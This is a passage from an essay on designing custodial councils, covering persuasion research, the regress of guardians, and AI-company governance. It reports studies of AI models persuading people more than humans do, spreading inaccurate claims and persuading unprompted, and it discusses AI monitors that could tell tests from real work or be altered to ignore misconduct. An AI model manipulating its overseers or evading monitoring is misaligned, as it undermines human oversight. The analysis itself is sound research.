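| Every 5 years | 20 | 18% |
| Every 10 years | 10 | 10% |
| Every 25 years | 4 | 4% |

The limit helps less if petitioners use the wait to prepare. With one petition every ten years, the risk over a century returns to 63% if preparation raises each petition's chance of success from 1% to 9.6%. The limit also has to apply to the question rather than to each petitioner, because ten groups that may each ask once a decade can together ask every year. But then an opponent of release could use up the decade's only petition by filing a deliberately weak one, so the council should hear all petitioners at the same session. Longer gaps also prolong any wrongful retention.

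The 63% figure assumes that every council faces the same risk every year. If half of all councils could never be persuaded and the other half had a 2% risk each year, the average risk in the first year would still be 1%, but only 43% of councils would be persuaded within a century. If persuaders improved, so that each council's initial 1% risk was multiplied by 1.02 every year, about 96% would be persuaded in that time.

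A limit on petitions also does not cover informal persuasion. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, 2026) audited five large language models in everyday conversations where nobody had asked them to persuade. The models used persuasive techniques in virtually all of the conversations, mostly appeals to logic and numbers. A council that hears petitions once a decade but consults an AI adviser every day is exposed to far more than ten attempts at persuasion in a century.

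### Two weeks of economics for federal judges

The best evidence about persuading people who resemble custodians comes from a course for US federal judges, who serve for life and pride themselves on independence. Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, studied the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges, which trained almost half of all federal judges between 1976 and 1999. Business and conservative foundations helped pay for it. Judges spent two weeks at a beachside hotel, with expenses covered and families welcome, and heard lectures from economists including Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. Appointees of both parties attended, and many praised the course, including Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a liberal Supreme Court justice, who described the teaching as intense.

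Judges who choose to study economics may differ from those who don't, so Ash and colleagues left out judges who never attended. They compared how each judge's decisions changed after the course with the decisions of judges on the same court who attended in other years. The organisers admitted applicants in order of application and often had more applicants than places, so a judge's year of attendance depended partly on luck. Courts also assign cases more or less at random, so it is unlikely that trained judges' decisions changed because they received different cases.

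After the course, appeal judges used about 0.3 standard deviations more economics vocabulary in their opinions, and they became about 16 percentage points more likely to vote against federal labour and environmental agencies. Trial judges became about 6 points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. The increase was 8 points for non-drug crimes, and smaller and statistically uncertain for drug crimes. This difference suggests that the content of the lectures mattered, because Friedman used to open his talks with the case for legalising drugs.

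The result on votes against the agencies is weaker than the prison result. In most versions of the analysis, judges' votes were already shifting against the agencies in the three years before they attended, so some may have signed up because they were changing their minds anyway. The effect on those votes also disappears when the analysis gives more weight to busier courts and years. The prison result holds under that weighting, but it is clearest in the first two years. The method cannot measure long-run effects, because the judges used for comparison eventually took the course too. The organisers also kept inviting judges to further events, so new friends and law clerks may have done some of the persuading.

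Even so, two weeks of teaching probably changed how experienced professionals decided cases, though nobody had asked them to decide any particular case differently. Ash and colleagues argue that judges would have seen through partisan lectures, and that economics persuaded them because its methods seem to limit what a teacher can conclude. The organisers invited liberal economists too, but one regular instructor recalled that they gave them topics where their politics hardly mattered. A persuader who expects to lose a petition could similarly change how custodians reason, years before anyone asks for a release.

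### How a known partisan can persuade without lying

Ash and colleagues explain the judges' response with a model by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, in which a biased adviser chooses what to test but must report the result honestly. Suppose a custodian thinks there is a 30% chance that a commitment should end, and will end it once that chance reaches 50%. An adviser who wants it to end designs a test that always comes out "ready" if the commitment should end, and comes out "ready" three times in seven if it should continue.

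The test then returns "ready" 60% of the time ($0.3+0.7\times\tfrac{3}{7}$), and half of those results are correct, which is just enough for a release. The custodian knows the adviser's motive and how the test works, and is told no lies, but the commitment still ends twice as often as it should because half of the releases are wrongful.

A custodian who insists on 90% certainty is much harder to exploit. The adviser's test can then give a false "ready" only about one time in 21, so releases happen 33% of the time and only a tenth of them are wrongful. Custodians who choose the tests themselves are even harder to exploit. A council that lets its AI adviser decide which questions to investigate gives up much of this protection, even if the adviser never says anything false.

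### Experiments with AI persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, talked to a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

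The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Many of the debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them study the AI, but they improved by only about a point, which could have been chance. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, which cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

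Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect.

These results are clearer than earlier ones. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference between AI and human persuaders, although AI did better in conversation than with a single message. The 2026 experiments are better evidence about conversation because they used strong, well-paid human opponents and large samples.

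Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. The facts-and-evidence instruction also made some models less accurate. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right under it and 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate. The errors seem to have been a by-product of persuasion, since telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. Roughly 40% of the persuasive effect remained after a month.

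Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average in those experiments. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, seemed to find a much larger benefit in short debates with 900 people. When the AI and human debaters were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time if it knew facts about its opponent such as age and politics. But their *Author Correction* (2026) fixed a calculation error and no longer found a statistically significant difference between GPT-4 with those facts and GPT-4 without them. This is only mildly reassuring for custodians, because the experiments drew on a short questionnaire, whereas an AI trying to persuade a judge or philosopher may have thirty years of their publications to draw on.

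*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion using quiz questions with right answers. Some of the 1,242 participants earned money for answering correctly, and others for persuading quiz takers to choose a particular answer, right or wrong. Quiz takers went along with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5% of the time and with paid humans 59.9% of the time. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, the figures were 45.7% and 35.4%. Claude's influence fell by about one percentage point with each question, mainly when it argued for wrong answers, so people seem to have learned to distrust it. They could learn this because they sometimes knew the right answer, which custodians judging a moral question rarely would.

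### From the public to a council

Custodians should be harder to persuade than these participants, partly because they would know the subject. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over humans was 5.4 points among people who already knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Custodians would also expect attempts to persuade them. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, showed some of their 3,208 American participants a short warning that AI models can be told to persuade and may present only one side. The warning cut the change in people's views by 48%, and also telling them which way the model would argue made no clear difference. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), an exercise in which people acted out the training of a language model cut the odds that an AI would persuade them by about 42%,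 though this result was barely statistically significant.

Halving each member's chance of being persuaded could cut a council's risk of giving way by much more than half. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. Suppose, for illustration, that nine custodians oppose a release that needs seven votes, and each has a 48% chance of changing sides. If they decide independently, at least seven will switch about 7% of the time. If each has a 24% chance, that falls to 0.1%. With one attempt a year for a century, the council would almost certainly give way at the higher rate, but would have only about a 10% chance of doing so at the lower one. Much of this protection disappears if one argument sways them all together.

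A council can also reduce the effect of persuasion by waiting. If it heard a petition, cut off contact with the petitioner and voted six months later, most of the effect would probably have worn off. But people in the experiments talked to strangers, usually for no more than about a quarter of an hour at a time, whereas custodians might work with the same adviser for years and come to trust it as a colleague. No experiment has measured the effect of such a relationship, and the judges' seminar suggests that training and status give little protection against a sustained and respectable effort to persuade.

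The evidence suggests that a single AI conversation would shift a forewarned expert's views less than the public's, but would still have some effect. A council would be unwise to assume a risk as low as one in 2,000 per petition.

### Approving something other than what the screen shows

A persuader may be able to get custodians to release a commitment by misleading them about what they are approving, without changing their minds about whether to release it. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, which required several authorised people to sign each transfer from its main wallet. The thieves had tampered with the software that displayed transactions, so the signers saw a routine transfer but signed a transaction that gave the thieves control of the wallet. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft.

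Requiring more signatures would have helped little if every signer had relied on the same display. Custodians need a way to check what they are signing without relying on the system that prepared it. For a money transfer, a separate device can decode the transaction and show where the funds will go.

A council deciding whether to end a long reflection would have a harder job, because it would probably rely on an AI-written summary of thousands of debates, and a summary can mislead by what it leaves out. The custodians could get summaries of the same debates from several teams working separately, read some of the debates themselves, and vote on the exact text of the order instead of a description of it.

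### When an argument is the evidence

On moral questions, custodians often have nothing like a price index against which to check a clever speech. If somebody argues that future people have a claim to settle space, the considerations in the argument are the evidence, and custodians can weigh them only by letting them have some influence. Custodians who resolve never to be persuaded will reject good reasons as well as tricks, and keeping them away from persuaders raises the same difficulty. Custodians need a way to tell persuasion from manipulation.

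Persuasion isn't necessarily manipulative when a speaker wants a particular outcome, stirs emotion, or tailors an argument to the audience. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in 1838 and became one of its most effective opponents, did all three. The anger and shame he stirred in his listeners helped them grasp what slavery was like, and he fitted his case to them by appealing to the Declaration of Independence and Christian scripture. A custodian who treated emotion or tailoring as proof of manipulation would have had to ignore him.

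Philosophers often say that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. That would exclude hypnosis and threats, but the AI models in these experiments persuaded best by giving people facts and evidence, which looks like an appeal to reason.

Falsehood is a better mark, and custodians should have somebody check an adviser's claims rather than rely on their own sense of being lied to. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people's suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate. But fact-checking misses one-sided selection of facts, and most moral premises are not facts that anybody can look up.

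Secrecy about method is another useful sign. In some of the 2025 experiments, a model drafted at least twelve replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one most likely to change the person's mind. A custodian who learned this would have good reason to discount the reply, because it was chosen for its effect on the listener. Listeners who learned how Douglass wrote his speeches would not have had to discount them. But disclosure doesn't show which arguments are bad. About half of the AI's effect survived Orchinik and Rand's warning, and their experiment could not show whether that half came from the better arguments.

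Speed may matter more than any of these. If an argument persuades only when it arrives as three dozen claims in fifteen minutes, it probably came too fast for the listener to check. Custodians can test for this by asking for the same case in writing, a few claims at a time, with a week to answer each part. A good argument should still persuade them at that pace.

Custodians can also ask whether the same adviser could have persuaded them of the opposite. In the quiz run by Liu and colleagues, persuaders argued for right and wrong answers about equally often. People agreed with Claude 89% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 46% of the time when it argued for a wrong one, so their agreement multiplied the odds that the answer was correct by about 1.9. For human persuaders, the rates were 85% and 35%, and agreement multiplied the odds by about 2.4. Claude persuaded people more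 often, but their agreement with it was slightly weaker evidence that the answer was correct.

A council could apply this test by having an adviser argue for release to some members and against it to others, then swapping the groups. If the adviser can move people ten points in either direction, the council learns little from either shift and should keep the commitment in force. If one side moves people much further, that side may have the better case, or the adviser may have argued harder for it. Using advisers from rival developers for the two sides would make it easier to rule out a difference in effort, provided the developers don't both want the same answer.

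## Who guards the guardians: the regress and the answers to it

Even custodians who resist threats, drift and clever arguments have power that they could abuse, so a cautious principal will want somebody to watch them. But the watcher has power too, and may also need watching. The chain of guards must go on forever, stop at someone whom nobody guards, or close in a circle. Since the supply of people is finite, every real arrangement has an unguarded guard or a circle. In Lohmann's costly override, for example, the chain stops at the government. Anyone who wants to answer Juvenal has to explain why an unguarded guard would behave well, or why guards in a circle would not cover for one another.

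### Why a longer chain does not help

Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, proved that adding guards to a finite chain does not help if guards care only about their own gain and neighbours in the chain can make corrupt deals. In the model, a monitor can pay to investigate a possible crime and then accuse the suspect. A second monitor can investigate whether the first made up the accusation, a third can investigate the second, and so on.

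A culprit who is caught will pay the monitor a bribe of up to the value of the punishment, so the reward for reporting must be at least as large as the punishment. But a large reward tempts monitors to accuse people without investigating. Because the next monitor will not always catch a false accuser, the punishment for a false accusation must be larger than the reward for making one. The next monitor can also be bribed, so their reward must be larger than the first monitor's.

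Suppose a false accuser has an 80% chance of being punished. If the first monitor's reward is 100, the punishment for a false accusation must be at least 125, and so must the second monitor's reward. The twelfth monitor's reward would have to exceed 1,100. If society can pay no more than 1,000, it can't keep the twelfth monitor honest. The eleventh can then make false accusations freely, and so can each earlier monitor, back to the first. Strulovici concludes that, on these assumptions, the answer to who guards the guardians is "no one", which shows how much institutions depend on people behaving ethically.

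### Guards who need no guard

Plato hoped to train people who would behave ethically without supervision. In the *Republic*, the guardians own no land or gold, eat together like soldiers in a camp, and go through decades of education and testing. The best of them begin to rule at fifty.

In the *Laws*, a later dialogue, Plato relies less on training alone. Auditors examine the officials of an imagined city, and Plato raises the problem of finding auditors who are better than the officials. Citizens elect men over fifty as auditors and honour them lavishly, but anyone may prosecute an auditor who becomes corrupt.

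The city also has a Nocturnal Council, which meets every day from dawn until sunrise. Its members include the ten oldest guardians of the laws, distinguished priests, and the present and past heads of education, and each brings a younger man whom the others must approve. They study the purpose of the laws and question citizens who have travelled abroad to learn how other cities live. At the end of the dialogue, the speakers agree to hand the city over to this council if they can create it. Nobody outside the council guards it, so the chain of guardians ends there, and the city relies on the members' education.

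A council overseeing a long reflection might resemble Plato's Nocturnal Council, with its respected elders, younger apprentices and reports from outside. But the Nocturnal Council judges the virtue of its own recruits, so it could drift as other self-electing boards do, and outsiders would have no independent way to tell if it had.

The early United States also relied on virtue. *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences* (Mittal, Rakove and Weingast, 2010) describes how Congress depended on the states for money but could not force them to pay, so each state had a reason to leave the bill to the others. In 1787 James Madison blamed "a mistaken confidence" in the justice, good faith and honour of the state legislatures. A long war had weakened their public spirit, which suggests that a guard's good conduct in easy years is poor evidence of how it will behave under strain.

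### People who enforce the rules by choice

In his Nobel lecture, Hurwicz distinguishes the game that the law describes from the "true game", which also includes bribery, fraud and every other illegal move. Rules are well enforced if breaking them leaves people worse off than obeying them. Some economists call an equilibrium self-enforcing because nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. Hurwicz objects that this compares only legal strategies. A custodian might gain nothing by casting a different honest vote but a great deal by selling the vote. The rules therefore need enforcers, who need enforcers in turn.

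Hurwicz suggests several ways to stop the regress. One is to use a device that needs no guard, such as one that slashes the tyres of cars leaving by the wrong exit. A more important one relies on people he calls intervenors, who have both the power to stop misconduct by guards below them and a sincere wish to do so. He thinks they are rare but do exist, for example among judges.

Selfish people can also do an intervenor's job. Hurwicz describes an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share up to theirs. Senior judicial officials broke up the scheme with a sting operation, which advanced their careers and protected them from blame. Voters can play a similar role by removing politicians who tolerate corrupt police.

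These examples show that the regress does not always defeat enforcement, but they do not show how a founder can get an intervenor to the top. Hurwicz also cites Prohibition as a case where enforcement never worked.

Myerson, who shared the 2007 prize with Hurwicz, addressed how to motivate enforcers in *Fundamental Theory of Institutions*, a 2009 lecture in Hurwicz's honour. The economists Gary Becker and George Stigler had shown in 1974 that an official stays honest only if exposure would cost at least the profit from abuse divided by the chance of being caught. If a custodian could sell a release for $10 million and had a one-in-four chance of being caught, keeping the post would have to be worth at least $40 million. No salary could be large enough to keep a custodian honest when the commitment affects a whole civilization.

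Large rewards also give whoever controls appointments a reason to convict honest officials and sell their posts. Myerson models a ruler who cannot see whether a governor is corrupt, only whether the province has a crisis, which is more likely under a corrupt governor but can happen under an honest one. Suppose each crisis must reduce the value of a governor's post by 10 to deter corruption, and governors rebel if their post is worth less than 20 to them. A post must then be worth at least 30 before a crisis for the governor to accept the penalty without rebelling. If a post was worth 35, the penalty should reduce it to 25, which is too low to absorb another penalty. The ruler does best to hold a trial that reinstates the governor at 30 with probability 5/6 and otherwise dismisses the governor with nothing, for an average of 25.

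In Myerson's account, the ruler would always rather dismiss the governor and sell the post. Other high officials must therefore watch the governor's trial, and the ruler has to treat the governor fairly because he needs their trust to stay in power. The officials he oversees thus keep even the ruler in check.

### Rival branches

Pennsylvania's constitution of 1776 gave most power to a single elected assembly and created a Council of Censors to check it. Every seven years, voters were to elect two members from Philadelphia and two from each county to investigate whether the government had obeyed the constitution. The council could censure officials, order impeachments and recommend that the assembly repeal laws. By a two-thirds vote, it could also call a convention to amend the constitution.

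The council met only once, from November 1783 to September 1784 with a long recess, and split between the parties already fighting over the constitution. The constitution's critics had a majority at first but not the two-thirds needed to call a convention, and its defenders later gained control and dropped the idea. The council reported many violations, but Madison wrote in *Federalist* 50 that he had never heard of its constitutional rulings changing what the legislature did. He added that its leading members had also led the parties, and that some had held office during the years they were judging. Pennsylvania abolished the council in its 1790 constitution. The design lasted longer in Vermont, which copied it in 1777 and kept it until 1870.

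In the next essay, *Federalist* 51, Madison argued for making the branches of government guard one another. The officials in each branch would have the power and a personal motive to resist the others, so that ambition would "counteract ambition". He still considered elections the main control and rivalry between the branches an extra precaution. The US Supreme Court checked another branch in 2026 when it kept the president from dismissing a Federal Reserve governor.

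In Hurwicz's simple version, guard A protects a treasure, B watches A, C watches B, and A watches C. If watching works, a single intervenor can keep the circle honest. But a circle of three corrupt guards can also last, because B has no reason to expose A if C won't punish B for keeping quiet. A circle is therefore much better at preserving honesty than at creating it. Strulovici adds that guards in a circle have indirect power over their own guards, which makes collusion easier.

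Myerson's theory also allows for good and bad circles. He calls rules enforceable if each person does best by obeying them when everyone else does, and many sets of rules can meet this condition in the same society. Which set prevails depends partly on what people expect of one another. Myerson therefore counts the first holders of high office as part of a constitution, along with its text. Founders of a custodial council should probably take at least as much care in choosing its first members as in writing the rules for replacing them.

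The branches also need to be real rivals. In El Salvador in 2021, the president's party and its allies controlled the legislature that replaced the constitutional judges, so the legislature had little reason to protect the court. Even capable founders find such problems hard to predict. Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2018) observe in *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future* that much of the debate over the US constitution was about what would happen under different rules, rather than which results the delegates preferred.

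### A president or a court

As the Weimar Republic was failing, German-speaking lawyers debated who should decide what the constitution means when branches of government disagree. In *The Guardian of the Constitution* (1931), Carl Schmitt chose the president, who was elected by the whole people for seven years and could use emergency powers under Article 48. Schmitt thought a court would act too late and would make political decisions while pretending to apply law.

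Hans Kelsen, who had helped design Austria's constitutional court, replied that same year that nobody should judge their own case, and that a president with emergency powers was one of the people most likely to break the constitution. Kelsen accepted that judges also make political choices, but a court at least does not hold the powers whose limits it decides.

In July 1932 President Paul von Hindenburg used Article 48 to let the national government take over Prussia, Germany's largest state. Prussia's ministers sued, and Schmitt helped argue the national government's case. In October the court let most of the takeover stand, though it ruled that the ministers still represented Prussia in the upper chamber of parliament. The following year, Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor and signed the decree that suspended basic civil liberties.

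Kelsen had the better argument, and West Germany set up a powerful constitutional court after the war. But Austria's court had already lost its independence. A 1930 reform ended its judges' terms, including Kelsen's, and the government disabled the court by decree in 1933. A guardian that is separate from the powers it limits has one less motive for abuse, but it still needs other people to defend it.

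### Paying a guard to pass secret tests

Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposes testing guards instead of adding more. Suppose Ann owns a restaurant and pays Bob to count the till each night and report whether any money is missing. If she pays a flat wage, Bob can skip the counting. If she pays a bonus for reporting a shortage, he can invent one. Ann can solve this by secretly taking money from the till on some nights and paying Bob only if his report matches what she did.

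Suppose she takes money one night in ten and counting costs Bob $10 in effort. She pays him $12 if he correctly reports that nothing is missing, $110 if he correctly reports a shortage, and nothing if he is wrong. These numbers are invented, but the payments follow Rahman's principle.

| What Bob does | Average pay | Cost of effort | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reports nothing missing, without counting | $10.80 | $0 | $10.80 |
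| Always reports a shortage, without counting | $11.00 | $0 | $11.00 |
| Counts and reports the truth | $21.80 | $10.00 | $11.80 |

Bob does best by counting. He can't tell a real theft from one of Ann's tests, so he will report thefts too, provided they are rarer than tests. The less often Ann tests, the larger the payment for correctly reporting a shortage must be. If she took money only one night in a hundred, it would have to exceed $1,000.

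Rahman gives real examples of such tests. US airport security adds images of bombs to inspectors' X-ray screens, and police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see whether the officers hand the wallets in. In a conference version, *But who will monitor the monitor?* (2009), Rahman concluded that "nobody needs to monitor the monitor".

That conclusion assumes someone trustworthy runs the tests. If Ann wanted to avoid paying Bob, she could lie about what she had taken. Rahman also admits the scheme can fail if the person being watched tells the monitor which answer will earn the payment. The chain of guardians still ends with whoever plans the tests and keeps them secret.

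Ann can tell whether Bob's answer is right because she knows whether she took the money. Someone testing custodians could submit a petition with a forged document or a faulty calculation and see whether they noticed. But a custodian who rejected every petition would pass all such tests. To detect wrongful retention, the tester would also have to submit petitions that deserved approval, and know that they did. That is possible if a release depends on something measurable, such as a price index, but nobody knows the right answer if it depends on whether humanity has reflected for long enough. Secret tests could show that the custodians read carefully and report honestly, but they would reveal little about their moral judgement.

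### The public as the last guard

The chain can also end in the public, because even a powerful ruler needs many people to cooperate. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) models the difficulty as a coordination problem. Suppose a ruler takes 3 from group A and nothing from group B. A group that resists loses 1, and the ruler returns what he took only if both groups resist. The numbers are again illustrative.

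| | B stays out | B resists |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays out** | A loses 3, B loses 0 | A loses 3, B loses 1 |
| **A resists** | A loses 4, B loses 0 | A loses 1, B loses 1 |

B is better off staying out whatever A does, so a ruler can survive by robbing one group at a time. This changes if the groups expect to need each other later. If B's refusal to help ended all cooperation, and the ruler then robbed A and B in alternate years, B would lose an average of 1.5 a year. B would lose only 1 by helping A now, so it would be better off helping unless it cared very little about the future.

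Both groups also have to agree on what counts as a violation. Hadfield and Weingast argue in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* that ordinary people can punish violations together only if they share a standard for what deserves punishment. The standard should be clear, stable, public and general, and some institution must be able to say what it requires.

Weingast applies the model to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. The Tories had backed the crown against their Whig rivals, but after James II turned against the Tories, the two parties joined to replace him. They then listed the crown's abuses in a declaration of rights, which made later violations easier to recognise. In an American example that Econlib quotes from Weingast, enough Federalist voters switched sides in 1800 to remove President John Adams, because they thought their own party was using power illegitimately.

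Resistance also needs organisation. Desierto and Koyama, in *The political power of civil society*, find in their model that groups are most effective when they include both political actors and ordinary citizens. A ruler can stop an unorganised crowd much larger than the number he can jail. Suppose a thousand people will protest unless they are certain to go to jail, and the ruler has a hundred cells. He publishes a ranked list and promises to jail the highest-ranked protesters first. The top hundred stay at home because they would certainly be jailed. The next hundred then face the same certainty, and so on down the list until nobody protests. Basu (2021), in *Conventions, Morals and Strategy*, recommends agreeing beforehand on conventions that limit a leader's power.

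A limit on presidential terms suits public enforcement because anyone can count terms, and popular resistance did defeat many of the attempts to evade one. "Do not end the long reflection too early" is much less suitable, because honest people will disagree about when it has been broken. The public could more easily enforce procedural rules, such as seven votes, published reasons and a year's delay. Founders who rely on the public should write such rules plainly enough for people who disagree about the release itself to agree on whether the custodians followed them. (Companies with shareholder failsafes give the last word to a much narrower public.)

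### An AI system as the guard

An AI system could read every document the custodians received, check their factual claims and compare their reasons with their votes. If this made investigation easy and detection certain, Strulovici's proof would no longer apply, because it relies on monitors sometimes missing wrongdoing. An AI system may also have no reason to take a bribe.

But people would then have to trust the AI monitor, as well as whoever trains it, updates it or decides what it looks for. A developer who wanted an early release could leave the custodians alone and change the monitor to ignore certain kinds of misconduct. Using a second AI system to check the first would raise the same problem of trust, and two systems with similar training might miss the same things.

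One advantage of AI monitors over human guards is that people can test copies of them on thousands of planted cases at little cost. The tests would still need known answers, and the results would be misleading if the monitor could tell a test from real work.

The principal can limit its trust in an AI monitor by letting the monitor publish evidence but not remove or overrule custodians. If the monitor raises a false alarm, people can examine the evidence and reject the alarm. Silence is harder to check, because nobody can easily tell whether the custodians behaved well or the monitor ignored their misconduct. Monitors from rival developers, each looking for misconduct the others had missed, would make a deliberate silence harder to arrange. People outside the council should also check some records themselves, including those in which no monitor has reported a problem.

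## Boards and trusts that can stop an AI company

Two leading AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Each has set up a small body that is supposed to hold it to that promise when the promise conflicts with profit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a trust that can choose most of its board. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a committee that can stop it from releasing a model.

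An AI company launches its model unless somebody stops it, so a board or trust that is absent, slow or badly informed lets the commitment lapse. Neglect therefore leads to wrongful release. In most of the earlier designs it led to wrongful retention, because the commitment stayed in force when a court never met or keyholders lost their shares.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust's five seats are for people with no financial interest in Anthropic. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it explained that only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so directors tend to put shareholders first, even though AI could badly harm people who own no shares. The Trust holds a single Class T share, which pays nothing but lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. The outside lawyers who drafted the arrangement describe it, in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate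 Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), as an attempt to fine-tune the levers of corporate governance.

The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to the company's prospectus (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They do get advance notice of some major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). A Wall Street Journal article, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), describes the Trust as able to block important decisions, but advance notice does not give the trustees a veto. To stop a model, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the directors would then have to overrule the chief executive. That last step is uncertain because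 Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, had seen no explicit rule requiring such decisions to go to the board (quoted in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust without its consent. Anthropic calls this a failsafe and says the Trust is an experiment that might need correcting. The required majority rises as the Trust gains power, but the announcement gave no figures. A 2024 blog post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that Anthropic had therefore not shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The same critic also worried that some shareholders can sue to enforce the trust agreement, but mostly withdrew this concern in *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation* after hearing that the arrangement is normal in Delaware and matters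 only if the Trust breaks its own rules.

The first objection still has force. In October 2026, loops found nothing in the company's charter that would let shareholders override the Trust, and concluded that the failsafe must be in the trust agreement. Anthropic had not published that agreement or a separate voting agreement that might restrict whom the Trust can appoint.

### The founders' share and the employees' vote

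Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes another single share, Class F, held by a company that the seven co-founders own. This share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors the Trust does not choose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that if most of the founders cannot agree, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the public's. The share ends once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Lichtenberg's figures imply that the founders own only about a tenth of Anthropic.

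The founders' share may also affect who can use the failsafe. If the failsafe required 75% of all votes, for example, and the founders' 50.1% counted, nobody could use it without the founders' support, while the founders would need only about half of the remaining votes. If it required 85%, they would need about 70% of the remaining votes. The Trust would be well protected against outside investors but much less so against the founders, who run the company it is supposed to check.

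Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which vote only on "certain limited matters". In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the planned shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Choosing directors is nearly all the Trust does, so this amounts to a check on whom it chooses. It resembles Lohmann's costly override in that the founders must first win over their staff.

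### Who has served, and what happened in February 2026

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, who have since elected their successors for one-year terms. Of the five, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remains. Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, left within months to avoid conflicts of interest. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, left in 2024 for a government post and joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026. Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, who both ran charities, have also left.

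The newer trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in July; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October. One seat was still empty that month. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had left it in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar acted improperly as a trustee, but trustees who might later work for the company have a reason not to upset it. A temporary ban on such moves would weaken that reason.

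Mowshowitz calls the Trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, which seems fair, since none of the four trustees in October had made a career in AI safety. A defender could reply that trustees need to judge directors rather than models, and that Bernanke has more experience than almost anyone of running an institution under political pressure.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind. This would have been a natural occasion for a custodian to act, because the company was releasing itself from its own commitment. The policy in force until then required the board to consult the Trust about changes, so the trustees could comment but not veto. Their advice does not appear to be public. They also could not have relied on a majority of the board, because directors appointed by the Trust became a majority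 only on 14 April, as the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston notes.

That majority lasted less than seven weeks. One of the four directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and loops found the seat still empty on 7 October. Trust appointees then held three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The Trust could have restored its majority by appointing somebody.

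### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had more direct legal power than Anthropic's trustees have now. It ran a non-profit that controlled the business, and no investor could vote its members out. Two of the six directors were the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the chair, Greg Brockman.

On Friday 17 November, the other four directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and removed Brockman as chair. Brockman resigned from the company within hours. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. On Saturday, investors pressed the board to take Altman back. Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. That night the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive.

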